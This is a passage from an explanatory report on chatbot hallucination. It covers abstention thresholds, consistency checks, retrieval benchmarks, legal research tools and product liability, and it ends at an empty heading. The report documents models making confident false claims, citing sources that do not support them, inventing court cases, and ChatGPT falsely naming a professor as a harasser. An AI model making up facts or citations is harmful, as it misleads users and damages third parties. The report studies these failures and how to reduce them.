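The developer first collects n questions with known answers, of the same kind that users will ask, and runs the system on them. The threshold is then the lowest one that satisfies

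- (w + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where w is the number of wrong answers that the system would still give and α is the highest acceptable wrong-answer share. With 999 test questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold can let through up to 49 wrong answers. The chance that the system answers the next question wrongly is then at most 5%, averaged over possible sets of test questions.

The guarantee works for any model and any confidence score, and the main extra work is collecting and marking the test questions. But it holds only if future questions resemble the test questions, so the developer has to repeat this work when the model or its users change. The guarantee is also only an average over all questions, and it limits wrong answers as a share of questions asked, not of questions answered. A system that answered only 10% of questions and got half of those wrong would therefore meet the 5% limit.

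A threshold also cannot fix a score that separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. Suppose the score is the agreement among ten answers to the same question, and on 8% of questions the model gives the same wrong answer all ten times. Those errors get the highest possible score, so any threshold that accepts unanimous right answers also accepts them. The system could meet a 5% error limit only by abstaining on every question.

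### Comparing two answers

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple consistency check on leading models of late 2025, using the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system returned the first answer. Otherwise, it returned "I don't know".

They report each system's accuracy and the net score described earlier, which deducts 1 point for each wrong answer. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.71 and 0.43, so it was right on 71% of the questions and wrong on 28%. The other figures in the table are calculated the same way, with rounding errors of about a percentage point.

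| Model | Right, unaided | Wrong, unaided | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models. The share of Gemini's answers that were right rose from about 72% to 87%, and GPT-5's rose from about 53% to 75%. The check removed only a third of Claude's wrong answers. Claude had already declined a third of the questions without the check, so its remaining errors may have been ones it tended to repeat. About a third of the other three models' errors also remained, which suggests that large models repeat some errors too.

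### Telling the model how it will be scored

All four models look worse on accuracy with the check, because it removes some right answers. Kalai and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question. The rule specified the credit for abstaining, which is equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. The table shows points per 100 questions, first without the check and then with it.

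| Model | Penalty 0, rule not stated | Penalty 0, rule stated | Penalty 1, rule not stated | Penalty 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

When the model is told the scoring rule, the version with the check scores higher at every penalty. With a penalty of 1, it scores higher even when the model doesn't know the rule, but the open rubric also lets it win at zero penalty. Abstaining is pointless there, so the model picks the better of its two answers, and the gain of one or two points comes from having a second try rather than from caution. The result supports the claim that open rubrics would let a developer adopt such a check without losing its place on an accuracy leaderboard,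 but it doesn't show that developers would adopt one.

Stating the rule also helped the models without the check. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 2 to 22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four of these models scored below zero even with the rule stated, worse than if they had abstained on every question. At a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 75%, and the models evidently answered many questions on which their chances were lower.

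Some newer models are more cautious. Based on the shares given earlier for AA-Omniscience, a different test, Gemini 4 Argon would score about +30 at a penalty of 9, and Claude Fable 5.2 would score about −29. Both would score well above zero at a penalty of 3.

### The price in unanswered questions

For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones per hundred questions. For GPT-5, it removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones. The check was worth using for all four models if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

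Internal detectors do not yet prevent many hallucinations without also blocking many correct answers. When Obeso and colleagues used their probe to stop doubtful answers on SimpleQA, they could not meaningfully reduce hallucinations without losing about half of the correct answers. They call this impractical, because users expect a chatbot to be both accurate and helpful.

OpenAI is right that a model can abstain when it is uncertain, but a company may have good commercial reasons not to let it do so often. The main one is that users notice a refusal immediately but may discover a false answer late or never. A chatbot that says "I don't know" to 30% of questions could therefore lose customers to a rival that guesses, even if those customers would be better off staying. Checks that use several answers also cost more to run and make the user wait longer.

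The cost of computing is the weaker part of the objection. *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, the notes that accompany OpenAI's code, lists what each model cost to run. This works out at roughly 0.4 cents per answer for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2 cents for Grok 4, including the comparisons. A company with a billion users might not pay that for every casual question, but it is tiny compared with the cost of a mistake in a legal filing.

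Losing customers is a more serious concern, but the figures above probably exaggerate it. SimpleQA uses questions chosen because they were hard for earlier models, so a chatbot with the same check would abstain much less often on everyday questions. When an answer is doubtful, the product can also search the web, ask a stronger model, leave out one claim or show the answer with a warning instead of refusing. Better detectors could reduce mistaken abstentions too. The small program that Nguyen and colleagues trained on a model's internal signals cut them by a factor of 2.5 and made better decisions overall.

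None of these experiments measured whether people abandon a chatbot that abstains more, so the objection remains a prediction. OpenAI and Google have both released models that abstain often, which shows that companies will sometimes accept the risk of losing users. They may not accept it for every kind of question, and they don't need to, because a company could require more confidence before its chatbot answers a question about drug doses than one about film trivia. Whether it does so will depend partly on how much of the harm from a wrong answer falls on the company rather than the user.

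## Does giving a chatbot sources to read fix the problem?

Access to sources prevents most wrong answers to short questions whose answers someone has written down. In Kalai and colleagues' test, GPT-5 answered 49% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web search and notes that about 3% of the questions are probably faulty, which leaves little room for improvement. But when difficult questions required long answers, the best search-equipped model tested in *HalluHard* still failed the paper's checks about 30% of the time, mostly by making claims that its cited sources did not support.

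### From question to citation

In retrieval, software fetches documents and adds them to the model's input along with the user's question. The documents may be web pages, court cases from a publisher's database, or a file the user supplied. The model's parameters do not change. A relevant passage makes the right words much more likely, but the model can still depart from it.

When a chatbot looks up sources to answer a question, errors can enter at every step. Suppose a tenant in Scotland asks how much notice a landlord must give. The model turns the question into a search query. A search engine returns a list of pages, often with a short extract from each, and the model or the software around it picks some to open. If the pages are long, the software may cut them into blocks and keep only those closest in meaning to the question. The model then reads the remaining text, writes an answer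 and adds citations.

| Step | What can go wrong | In the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The model doesn't search, or omits a detail that matters | The query leaves out "Scotland" |
| Search | Nothing relevant comes back, and the model answers from memory | The results are all advertisements for letting agents |
| Selection | The model trusts a bad or outdated source | It opens a page written before the law changed |
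| Reading | The model misreads the page or sees only part of it | The exceptions are in a block that the software dropped |
| Answer | The model blends two sources or adds a detail from memory | It combines the English notice period with the Scottish exceptions |
| Citation | The cited page doesn't make the claim | The link leads to a real government page that gives no such period |

An early error can remain uncorrected through all the later steps. If the query leaves out "Scotland", the chatbot may read an English page accurately, cite it correctly and still mislead the tenant. Experiments by Hintsanen and by Shi and colleagues showed that contradictory or corrupted sources cause similar problems.

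Citation errors are hard for users to spot because a link looks like evidence. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced the test. The paper is real and the model gave its details correctly, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A court case in Munich about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, also involved a false claim that did not appear in the sources.

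### Summarising a supplied text

When a user supplies the text, the chatbot has nothing to search for, so its errors come from reading and writing. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a public leaderboard for this task. Each model summarises the same articles, and an automatic judge, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, checks whether the article supports each summary. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which Vectara staff helped to write, found that models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the text in front of them. ("RAG" is short for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering with fetched documents.)

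By 2025 the best models had hallucination rates below 2% on the original articles, so the test barely distinguished between them. In November 2025 Vectara launched a new version with a larger and harder set of articles, which it keeps private. At launch, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all had rates above 10%. The rates were higher because the articles were harder, so a rate from either version is a poor guide to how a model will do on texts of a different length or kind.

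The leaderboard checks summaries only against the article, so a summary that repeats the article's errors passes. The judge is a language model and makes some mistakes.

In August 2026, Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested models on 204 questions about figures that were missing from a long document. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence 98.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, but Claude Opus 4.8 did so only 81.4% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but its score isn't directly comparable because it was tested in an agentic set-up, which lets a model work in several steps.

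GPT-5.5's result is surprising because its hallucination rate was 86% on AA-Omniscience, where models have no sources. A model that often hallucinates when answering from memory can evidently still notice when a document lacks a figure. One reason may be that it can search the document for the figure but has no list of its memories to search. But the document test covers only missing figures, and a model that notices a gap may still misread a figure that is there.

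### Legal research

Legal publishers were early to sell chatbots with retrieval, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). In 2024 they put about 200 legal questions to three commercial research tools and to GPT-4, which had no legal database, and marked the answers by hand. Some questions were ordinary research tasks, some concerned recent changes in the law, and some contained a false premise. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

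Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4's rate was 43%, so retrieval helped, but much less than the advertising implied. Lexis+ AI was also far more useful than Ask Practical Law AI, despite their similar hallucination rates. Lexis+ AI gave a correct and properly sourced answer to about 65% of the questions. Ask Practical Law AI gave an incomplete answer, or none, to more than 60%, and was right only slightly more often than it was wrong.

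Two of the errors show why a good database is not enough. Westlaw's tool cited the federal bankruptcy rules for a statement they do not contain. Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which comes from a 1992 decision that the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Thousands of later documents discuss that decision, so a search engine will readily find it, but a lawyer has to know that it is no longer good law.

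Both the products and the models behind them have changed since 2024, so these rates are out of date. Fan and colleagues built a set of legal questions, reusing about 200 from the Stanford study, and put them to general chatbots. With web search, about 33% of the claims they checked from Claude Opus 4.5 failed, as did 36% of those from GPT-5.2-thinking. Comparing these figures with Westlaw's similar old rate would be misleading, because the Stanford researchers counted whole answers, while Fan and colleagues counted single claims, and a legal answer can contain dozens of claims.

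Retrieval should at least prevent the invented cases that have turned up in court filings, because anyone can check whether a case exists by searching a register for its name. That check won't catch a real case cited for a rule it never laid down, so someone still has to read the judgment.

### News and public information

A model's training data ends months before people use the model, so a chatbot needs search to answer questions about the news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested how well this works. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries marked about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Some answers named Francis as the current pope after his death in April 2025.

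The 45% includes problems other than hallucination. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of the answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20%, and these included outdated information as well as invented details. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. An answer with a missing link may still be true, though it inconveniences the reader and gives the broadcaster whose work the chatbot used a legitimate complaint.

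Full Fact, a fact-checking charity in the United Kingdom, published more recent evidence in October 2026 in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first in a series of reports. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and for this report they marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The staff judged whether the answers were accurate, current, consistent and balanced, and whether they made their sources and uncertainty clear.

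Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots repeatedly made subtler mistakes, such as presenting old figures or policies as current. Several described rules for one of the UK's four nations as if they applied in all of them. The chatbots were also uneven in naming their sources, and in a handful of cases gave plainly inconsistent answers over time. Full Fact points out that outdated answers matter most when they concern people's rights or entitlements.

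Few of these faults seem to be pure invention. A rule for England that a chatbot applies to Scotland probably comes from an accurate page, and an old benefit rate was once correct. Such errors are harder to detect than an invented court case, because someone who checks the answer may find the same outdated page. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots mislead people about public affairs. But repeating the questions shows that a chatbot can answer a question well once and badly the next time, as Kelly and colleagues also found with easy questions.

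### Long conversations with citations

Fan and colleagues' HalluHard test comes closest to how people use chatbots for serious research. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Each conversation has three rounds, with a second language model playing the user and asking natural follow-up questions. Every question outside programming comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

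To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three fields with citations and checked five randomly chosen claims per answer, for up to 1,500 claims per model in each field. Their automatic judge searches for the cited source, opens the full text (including PDF files) and selects the most relevant passages. A claim fails if its source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support it. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge instead checks them for software packages or functions that don't exist, and one such error fails the whole answer.

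The table shows the percentage that failed for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
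| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search lowered both models' average hallucination rates, halving Claude's and cutting GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. It greatly improved answers about research papers and medical guidelines, but its effect in law and programming varied with the model. The rate rose for GPT-5.2 in law and for Claude in programming, but those increases were only 2 and 3 percentage points, and chance could easily produce them in samples of this size. Fan and colleagues could not include Gemini in the comparison because their judge could not open the links that Gemini's search tool returned.

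Search may help less in law because many of the legal questions require applying a well-known rule. One asks whether a witness may testify that, the night before an alleged assault, a mechanic talked about leaving for a city 1,000 miles away. The rules of evidence are in textbooks, and the difficulty is in applying them. Turning on reasoning without search cut GPT-5.2's hallucination rate in law from 46.4% to 33.5%.

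The high rates without search do not mean that most of the models' statements were false, because a true statement also fails if the model attaches the wrong source to it. It is very hard to recall exactly which paper supports which detail. The judge is also imperfect. On about 120 claims from ten research answers, it agreed with two human annotators on 97% of the references but only 88% of the content. The humans agreed with each other on about 93% of both.

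Fan and colleagues also separated bad references from unsupported content in the research questions:

| Model | Bad reference | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed more than three-quarters of the bad references from both Claude and GPT-5.2. It reduced errors in content much less, particularly for GPT-5.2, which still made unsupported claims about half the time. Fan and colleagues suggest one reason is that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from a search result. A model might therefore find the right paper but read only its summary. Claude cited more encyclopedias and fewer research papers than GPT-5.2, so its lower rate of unsupported claims may be partly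 due to sources that were easier to open, as well as to better reading. If so, better tools for opening files would remove some of these errors without any change to the model.

In the three fields with citations, the failure rate rose as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared in later ones, apparently because the model relies on its own earlier text. In programming, the failure rate fell, because those conversations tend to start with a broad request and narrow to fixing one function, which gives the model fewer chances to make things up.

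### Can a chatbot look everything up?

Some people conclude that errors of memory will soon stop mattering, since a chatbot that can search does not need to rely on memory. The SimpleQA results support this view for short questions. Others argue that no system can look up every statement it makes. A long answer may contain 50 claims, some pieced together from several pages, and the model has to select which ones to check. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, there may be no sign that a search is needed.

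Cost is a weak argument for that second view. Judging ten HalluHard answers, which contained about 120 claims, took roughly 11 cents in search fees, though running the judge model cost more. Human annotators took about ten hours to check a similar set of claims. A company could afford to have software check every claim in a legal memo or a medical summary, even if it would not do so for casual chat. The stronger argument is that the checker also has to read and interpret sources, and the HalluHard judge model's verdicts on content differed from people's for roughly one claim in eight.

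Search is most useful for facts that are rare but recorded. The singleton bound implies that a pretrained model will tend to get such facts wrong, but a search engine may need only one page to find them. Fan and colleagues found that models need this help most with things that are obscure but real. In a separate experiment with short questions, they asked models about both little-known and invented artworks and papers. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and guess about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that real items leave faint traces in the training data, enough to make a guess worthwhile. The same familiarity might lead a model to skip a search it needs, although the experiment did not test this.

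Search cannot supply facts that nobody has recorded or that exist only in a private archive. For example, a chatbot that can search the whole web still cannot read a dissertation whose only copy is in an attic. Fan and colleagues expect this problem to last because new and obscure facts keep appearing. They are more hopeful about unsupported citations, which should become less common with more computing and more careful reading of full documents.

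What a chatbot can conclude from a search that finds nothing depends on the source. If a complete register of court decisions has no entry for a case, the case almost certainly does not exist. But a person has a birthday even if no web page lists it, so the chatbot should reply that it could not find the date. Even with retrieval, then, the chatbot must decide whether its evidence is good enough to give an answer, just as it must when answering from memory.

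## If hallucination is inherent, does it follow that chatbots should be restricted?

It does not follow, because a fault that nobody can fully remove may still be too rare or too mild to justify a restriction. A fault may also justify a restriction now even if engineers will remove it next year. The case for restricting a chatbot depends on how often it is wrong in a particular use, how bad the results are, whether the user can check the answer, and who is harmed. There is fairly good evidence on these points for court filings but very little for health.

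### The argument and its premises

Written out, the argument is:

1. Chatbots sometimes state falsehoods with confidence.
2. Nobody can fully fix this fault.
3. Companies should not be free to sell a product that has a dangerous fault nobody can fully fix.
4. Governments should therefore restrict or ban chatbots.

Premise 1 is true because chatbots state falsehoods. Premise 2 is true if it means no system can answer every possible question correctly, but the impossibility proofs are no reason to think that errors must be common in ordinary use. Premise 3 concerns dangerous faults, so the argument works only if the remaining falsehoods are dangerous. No proof about computation can show that they are, because an unfixable fault can be too rare for anyone to need protection from it.

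"Free to sell" is ambiguous too. Premise 3 may mean only that some rules should apply to such products. That is plausible, but it only supports the conclusion that some rules should apply to chatbots. If premise 3 means that ordinary people should not be able to buy these products, then cars, ladders and many medicines are counterexamples. No engineer can make a car that never hurts anyone, but governments let companies sell cars subject to safety standards, driving licences and compulsory insurance.

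Whether hallucination can be fixed doesn't settle whether chatbots should be restricted. Suppose a chatbot often gave fatal drug doses and its developer was certain to fix this within five years. A regulator would still have good reason to stop it from answering questions about doses in the meantime. Permanence affects how long a restriction should last and whether it is worth setting up lasting arrangements, such as having a second person check every answer.

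In an early statement of the view that hallucination is inherent, the linguist Emily Bender said of chatbot falsehoods, "This isn't fixable" (Fortune, 2023). She traced them to a mismatch between the technology and its proposed uses. If that is the cause, the remedy is to limit the uses that don't fit, which is narrower than restricting chatbots in general. Someone could accept Bender's view without objecting to a chatbot that drafts birthday poems.

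### Opposite conclusions from the same fact

Supporters and opponents of restricting chatbots both argue from the claim that hallucination is inherent, and both could argue equally well from the claim that it is fixable.

| | Argument for leniency | Argument for strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fix it | It is unfair to blame a company for the unavoidable | A known, permanent fault calls for permanent limits |
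| Developers can fix it | The problem will soon pass, so new rules would be out of date | A company that could fix the fault and doesn't is to blame |

According to DSK Legal's *AI Hallucinations*, AI companies argue that hallucination is an inherent limitation, which leaves users to verify the answers. It would be unfair to blame developers for not preventing every false answer if that is impossible, but they still decide how readily their chatbots guess, whether the chatbots search before answering and what the advertisements promise. For instance, Gemini 4 Argon gives far fewer wrong answers on AA-Omniscience than Claude Fable 5.2 because its developer chose to have it withhold far more.

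Excusing chatbot errors because they are unavoidable would also excuse human errors, which are just as unavoidable. Willison (2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who says that a company would be liable if its human writers produced inaccurate summaries. Schneier argues that accepting "faulty AI" as an excuse would reward companies for replacing their staff with software.

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) offers a case for restriction. It argues that if fabrication can be calculated from a model's design and input, it is a foreseeable engineering risk and not a freak accident. Under existing law, the most immediate effect is on lawyers, who can no longer claim to be surprised by an invented case. This is a good argument for a duty to take precautions, but it doesn't show that the right precaution is a ban, since driving is legal even though road accidents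 are foreseeable.

If hallucination can be fixed, it is natural to conclude that there is a duty to fix it, at least where the benefits of the fix outweigh its drawbacks. Much hallucination is fixable in this sense. For example, the two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tried removed many wrong answers, though it also removed some right ones. So some hallucination can be avoided now, with the loss of some right answers, and some cannot. A rule that treated all hallucination as inherent, or all of it as fixable, would be wrong about part of it.

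### Unavoidably unsafe products

For decades, American law has dealt with risks that cannot be removed. In 1965 the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential but non-binding summary of the law, set out a rule of strict liability, under which the seller of an unreasonably dangerous product pays for the physical harm it causes, even if the seller was not careless. *Comment k*, as published on The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site, makes an exception for "unavoidably unsafe products". Its main example is the Pasteur rabies vaccine, which quite often had very serious effects. Because rabies was always fatal, doctors were still right to use the vaccine and companies to sell it.

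The exception applies only if the seller prepares the product properly and gives a proper warning, and if the benefits make the known risk a reasonable one. Comment k adds that, because of these risks, patients can legally get many such drugs only through a doctor. The unavoidable risk is therefore a reason both to spare the maker strict liability and to limit who can obtain the product.

Courts have kept the exception narrow. *Kearl v. Lederle Laboratories* (1985), a California decision about a polio vaccine, left makers of unavoidably unsafe products strictly liable for manufacturing defects, but liable for poor warnings only if they were negligent. In *White v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (1988), the judges of the Ohio Supreme Court agreed that drugs and vaccines do not qualify automatically and that courts must decide case by case. The majority found the whooping cough vaccine in that case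 unavoidably unsafe, but Justice Douglas disagreed.

A chatbot would meet these conditions only in part. Comment k covers products that nobody can make safe "in the present state of human knowledge", so errors that developers already know how to prevent would not qualify, and the exception would narrow with each new method of prevention. A chatbot's benefits also vary much more than a vaccine's. A patient exposed to rabies faced death without the vaccine, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a film can look up the answer elsewhere. Most people also use chatbots without a doctor's involvement. The 1965 rule concerns physical harm, so it would not cover an invented court case. The doctrine is more useful as a model for reasoning about risks that cannot be removed than as a rule that courts could apply directly to hallucination.

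Some scholars reject the exception even for drugs. In *Generic Product Risks*, Page argues that makers should be strictly liable for risks that come from a product's design or nature rather than from a manufacturing flaw. Hallucination would be such a risk, since every copy of a model has it. Strict liability can be justified without blaming the maker. Sharkey (2024) explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that courts adopted it for manufacturing defects partly because a company can spread the losses among all its customers through insurance or higher prices.

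Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, thinks the current version of strict liability could penalise AI companies for adding safety measures. Under the 1998 *Restatement*, a product malfunctions when it departs from what the manufacturer intended. An airbag that inflates exactly as designed has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is still hurt. But developers often write AI safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash", so every failure counts as a malfunction, however careful the design. Geistfeld calls this penalty a "perfection tax" in The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*. Geistfeld would instead ask whether the system performed more dangerously than consumers expect after an adequate warning about its inherent dangers.

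Geistfeld's test would not make a company liable for every hallucination. The test would depend heavily on what counts as an adequate warning, since a company could otherwise lower expectations in small print while raising them in its advertisements.

To decide whether a product's design is defective, most American courts weigh its risks against its benefits. A more demanding test, from the 1998 *Restatement*, requires the injured person to identify a different design that would have reduced the risk and kept the benefits. Under either test, a court would not need to decide whether hallucination is inherent. It could ask whether the developer could have made this chatbot wrong less often without making it much less useful.

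Sharkey favours regulating AI much as the United States regulates medicines, with review before sale and lawsuits afterwards. Clinical trials reveal only some of a drug's risks, because far more people, and a wider range of people, take it once it is on sale. Lawsuits then reveal others and push the maker to revise the label. Ramakrishnan warns that at the leading AI companies, the threat of liability may instead discourage developers from investigating risks that nobody else is well placed to find. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether the law also requires companies to test and report.

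The medical comparison supports restriction in one important respect. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions after seeing evidence that it works for them, whereas chatbot companies release one product for everything from homework to chest pain. If the comparison holds, chatbots should be judged on evidence for each risky use rather than as a whole.

### The human baseline

Unavoidable error is not enough to justify a ban, because the same reasoning would also ban medicine. Doctors miss diagnoses, lawyers misread judgments and search engines return pages containing false information.

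The law professor Ryan Abbott has proposed that courts judge an autonomous computer as they would a reasonable person in the same role. Under this test, a chatbot would not be at fault if it made fewer mistakes than a careful professional. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, replies that products liability could require more, for example if consumers came to expect more safety than a human could provide or if another design would slightly reduce a risk that affects huge numbers of people. This seems right, because doing better than a person is a good reason to allow a product on the market but doesn't excuse its maker for leaving out a cheap safeguard.

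Few studies directly compare chatbots with the alternatives. AA-Omniscience and HalluHard compare models with one another, not with doctors or lawyers. Sharkey cites a 2023 comparison with Google search, but the systems tested are now obsolete. In that comparison, two GPT models and the search chatbot Perplexity were at least as accurate as Google, though they struggled with questions that contained a false premise.

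Even if chatbots and professionals made errors at the same rate, their errors would not be equally harmful. One doctor's false belief affects that doctor's patients, but a false answer that a popular model repeats can reach everyone who asks the question. A client can also complain to a lawyer's professional body, and the lawyer may carry insurance. But a developer can correct a model for all its users at once, which nobody can do for a profession.

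The comparison also depends on what the user would otherwise have done. A patient who would have seen a doctor loses something by relying on a slightly worse chatbot, but someone who would have guessed or asked a friend may gain. People who represent themselves in court may also gain, because they have no lawyer, but that also leaves them with nobody to catch the chatbot's mistakes.

### Invented cases in court

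The best-documented harm is in the courts. Damien Charlotin, who teaches law and data analysis in Paris, started the public database *AI Hallucination Cases* in 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations, though in some of them the use of AI remained unconfirmed. The total rose from about 712 at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

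A lower figure appears to be mislabeled. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives 1,598 American cases by June 2026, but this must be the worldwide total. The database had only 1,455 cases from all countries in mid-May, and when the legal data company Vaquill (2026) downloaded it in October, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases were American.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He mainly credits better AI models and tools, though lawyers may also be checking chatbots' output more because of fines and embarrassment. Some of the fall may disappear as older decisions come to light. The database now contains 944 cases from before 2026, about 230 more than it did when that year began.

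None of this gives a rate, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI or how many fake citations went unnoticed. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered, and that the problem is not major. That is a reasonable judgment about the courts as a whole, but it is less comforting for the people involved.

Vaquill counted 885 American cases involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Among the lawyers' cases with a recorded sum, the median penalty was $3,000 and the largest exceeded $110,000. People without a lawyer can lose their case as well as money. In a 2023 Maine case against the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the court dismissed a self-represented plaintiff's complaint and ordered the plaintiff to pay the other side's costs. Opponents and judges also lose time over cited cases that do not exist.

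*England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases affected by AI misuse in England and Wales in 2026. In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had invented. The count also includes misuse that could happen even if chatbots never hallucinated. For example, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot for a victim's statement that would make a judge weep and achieve the highest sentence.

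Court citations are among the easiest chatbot claims to check, yet people have still filed made-up ones. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case, the New York lawyers said their limited research subscription had made it hard to find precedents. When the court questioned the citations, they handed in copies of the judgments, which ChatGPT had also made up. So a user's ability to check an answer is weak evidence that they will.

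### Consultants, scientists and patients

In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm partially refunded the government for a review priced at about AU$440,000, because the review contained invented academic references and an invented quotation. Voss, who reports the refund, does not say whether the errors affected the review's conclusions. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, June 2026) describes a similar embarrassment at another large consultancy. Buyers like the Australian government can demand their money back, but many people harmed by a false answer have no contract with anyone who used the chatbot.

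Fake references in scientific papers show how a small harm can spread widely. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 citations were hallucinated in 2025 alone. The audit includes papers from before chatbots were common, which provide a rough human baseline, and it found a sharp rise afterwards. Each fake reference may waste only a few minutes of a reader's time, but moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them, and the harm falls on readers and science rather than on the company that made the model.

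False answers about individuals can do more damage. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes how ChatGPT falsely included an American law professor in a list of legal scholars who had sexually harassed someone, and cited a *Washington Post* report that did not exist. Warning users to check a chatbot's answers does little to protect someone who never used it.

The evidence on harm to health is weak, even though the stakes are high. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a lawsuit by a Florida pastor, who alleges that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT caused a delay in seeking care until a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of an artery in the lungs, occurred. A complaint gives only one side's account, and one case cannot show how often such harm occurs. HalluHard measures how often chatbots' claims fail its checks, and about 29% of those it checked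 from Claude Opus 4.5's medical answers failed even with web search. But a true claim with the wrong source also fails, and the researchers did not follow any patients. A study of harm would have to count both the people who stayed away from a doctor because of bad answers and those who saw one in time because of good answers.

### Who can check?

In the essay on medical products, Sharkey suggests asking who could have prevented a harm most cheaply, the party economists call the "cheapest cost avoider". For a court citation, that is usually the lawyer, who can search for the case in a few minutes and whose job includes checking it. A patient who asks about chest pain may have no way to check the chatbot's answer except to see a doctor, and the answer may have made that seem unnecessary. The developer is then better placed to prevent the harm. This difference is a stronger reason than anything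 in the theory of computation to treat the two uses differently.

Li and colleagues add that users may check less as chatbots improve, because people rely more uncritically on a system that seems more authoritative. They call this the "accuracy paradox". Their argument is mainly conceptual, but a simple calculation shows when the loss of checking could outweigh the gain in accuracy. Suppose the share of wrong answers falls from 10% to 1%, and the user stops checking altogether. The user now accepts false answers to 1% of questions, which is worse than before only if they had been catching more than nine errors in ten. A conscientious lawyer might have caught that many, but a casual user almost certainly did not. The paradox is therefore a better reason to worry about professionals than about the general public.

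### A billion questions a day

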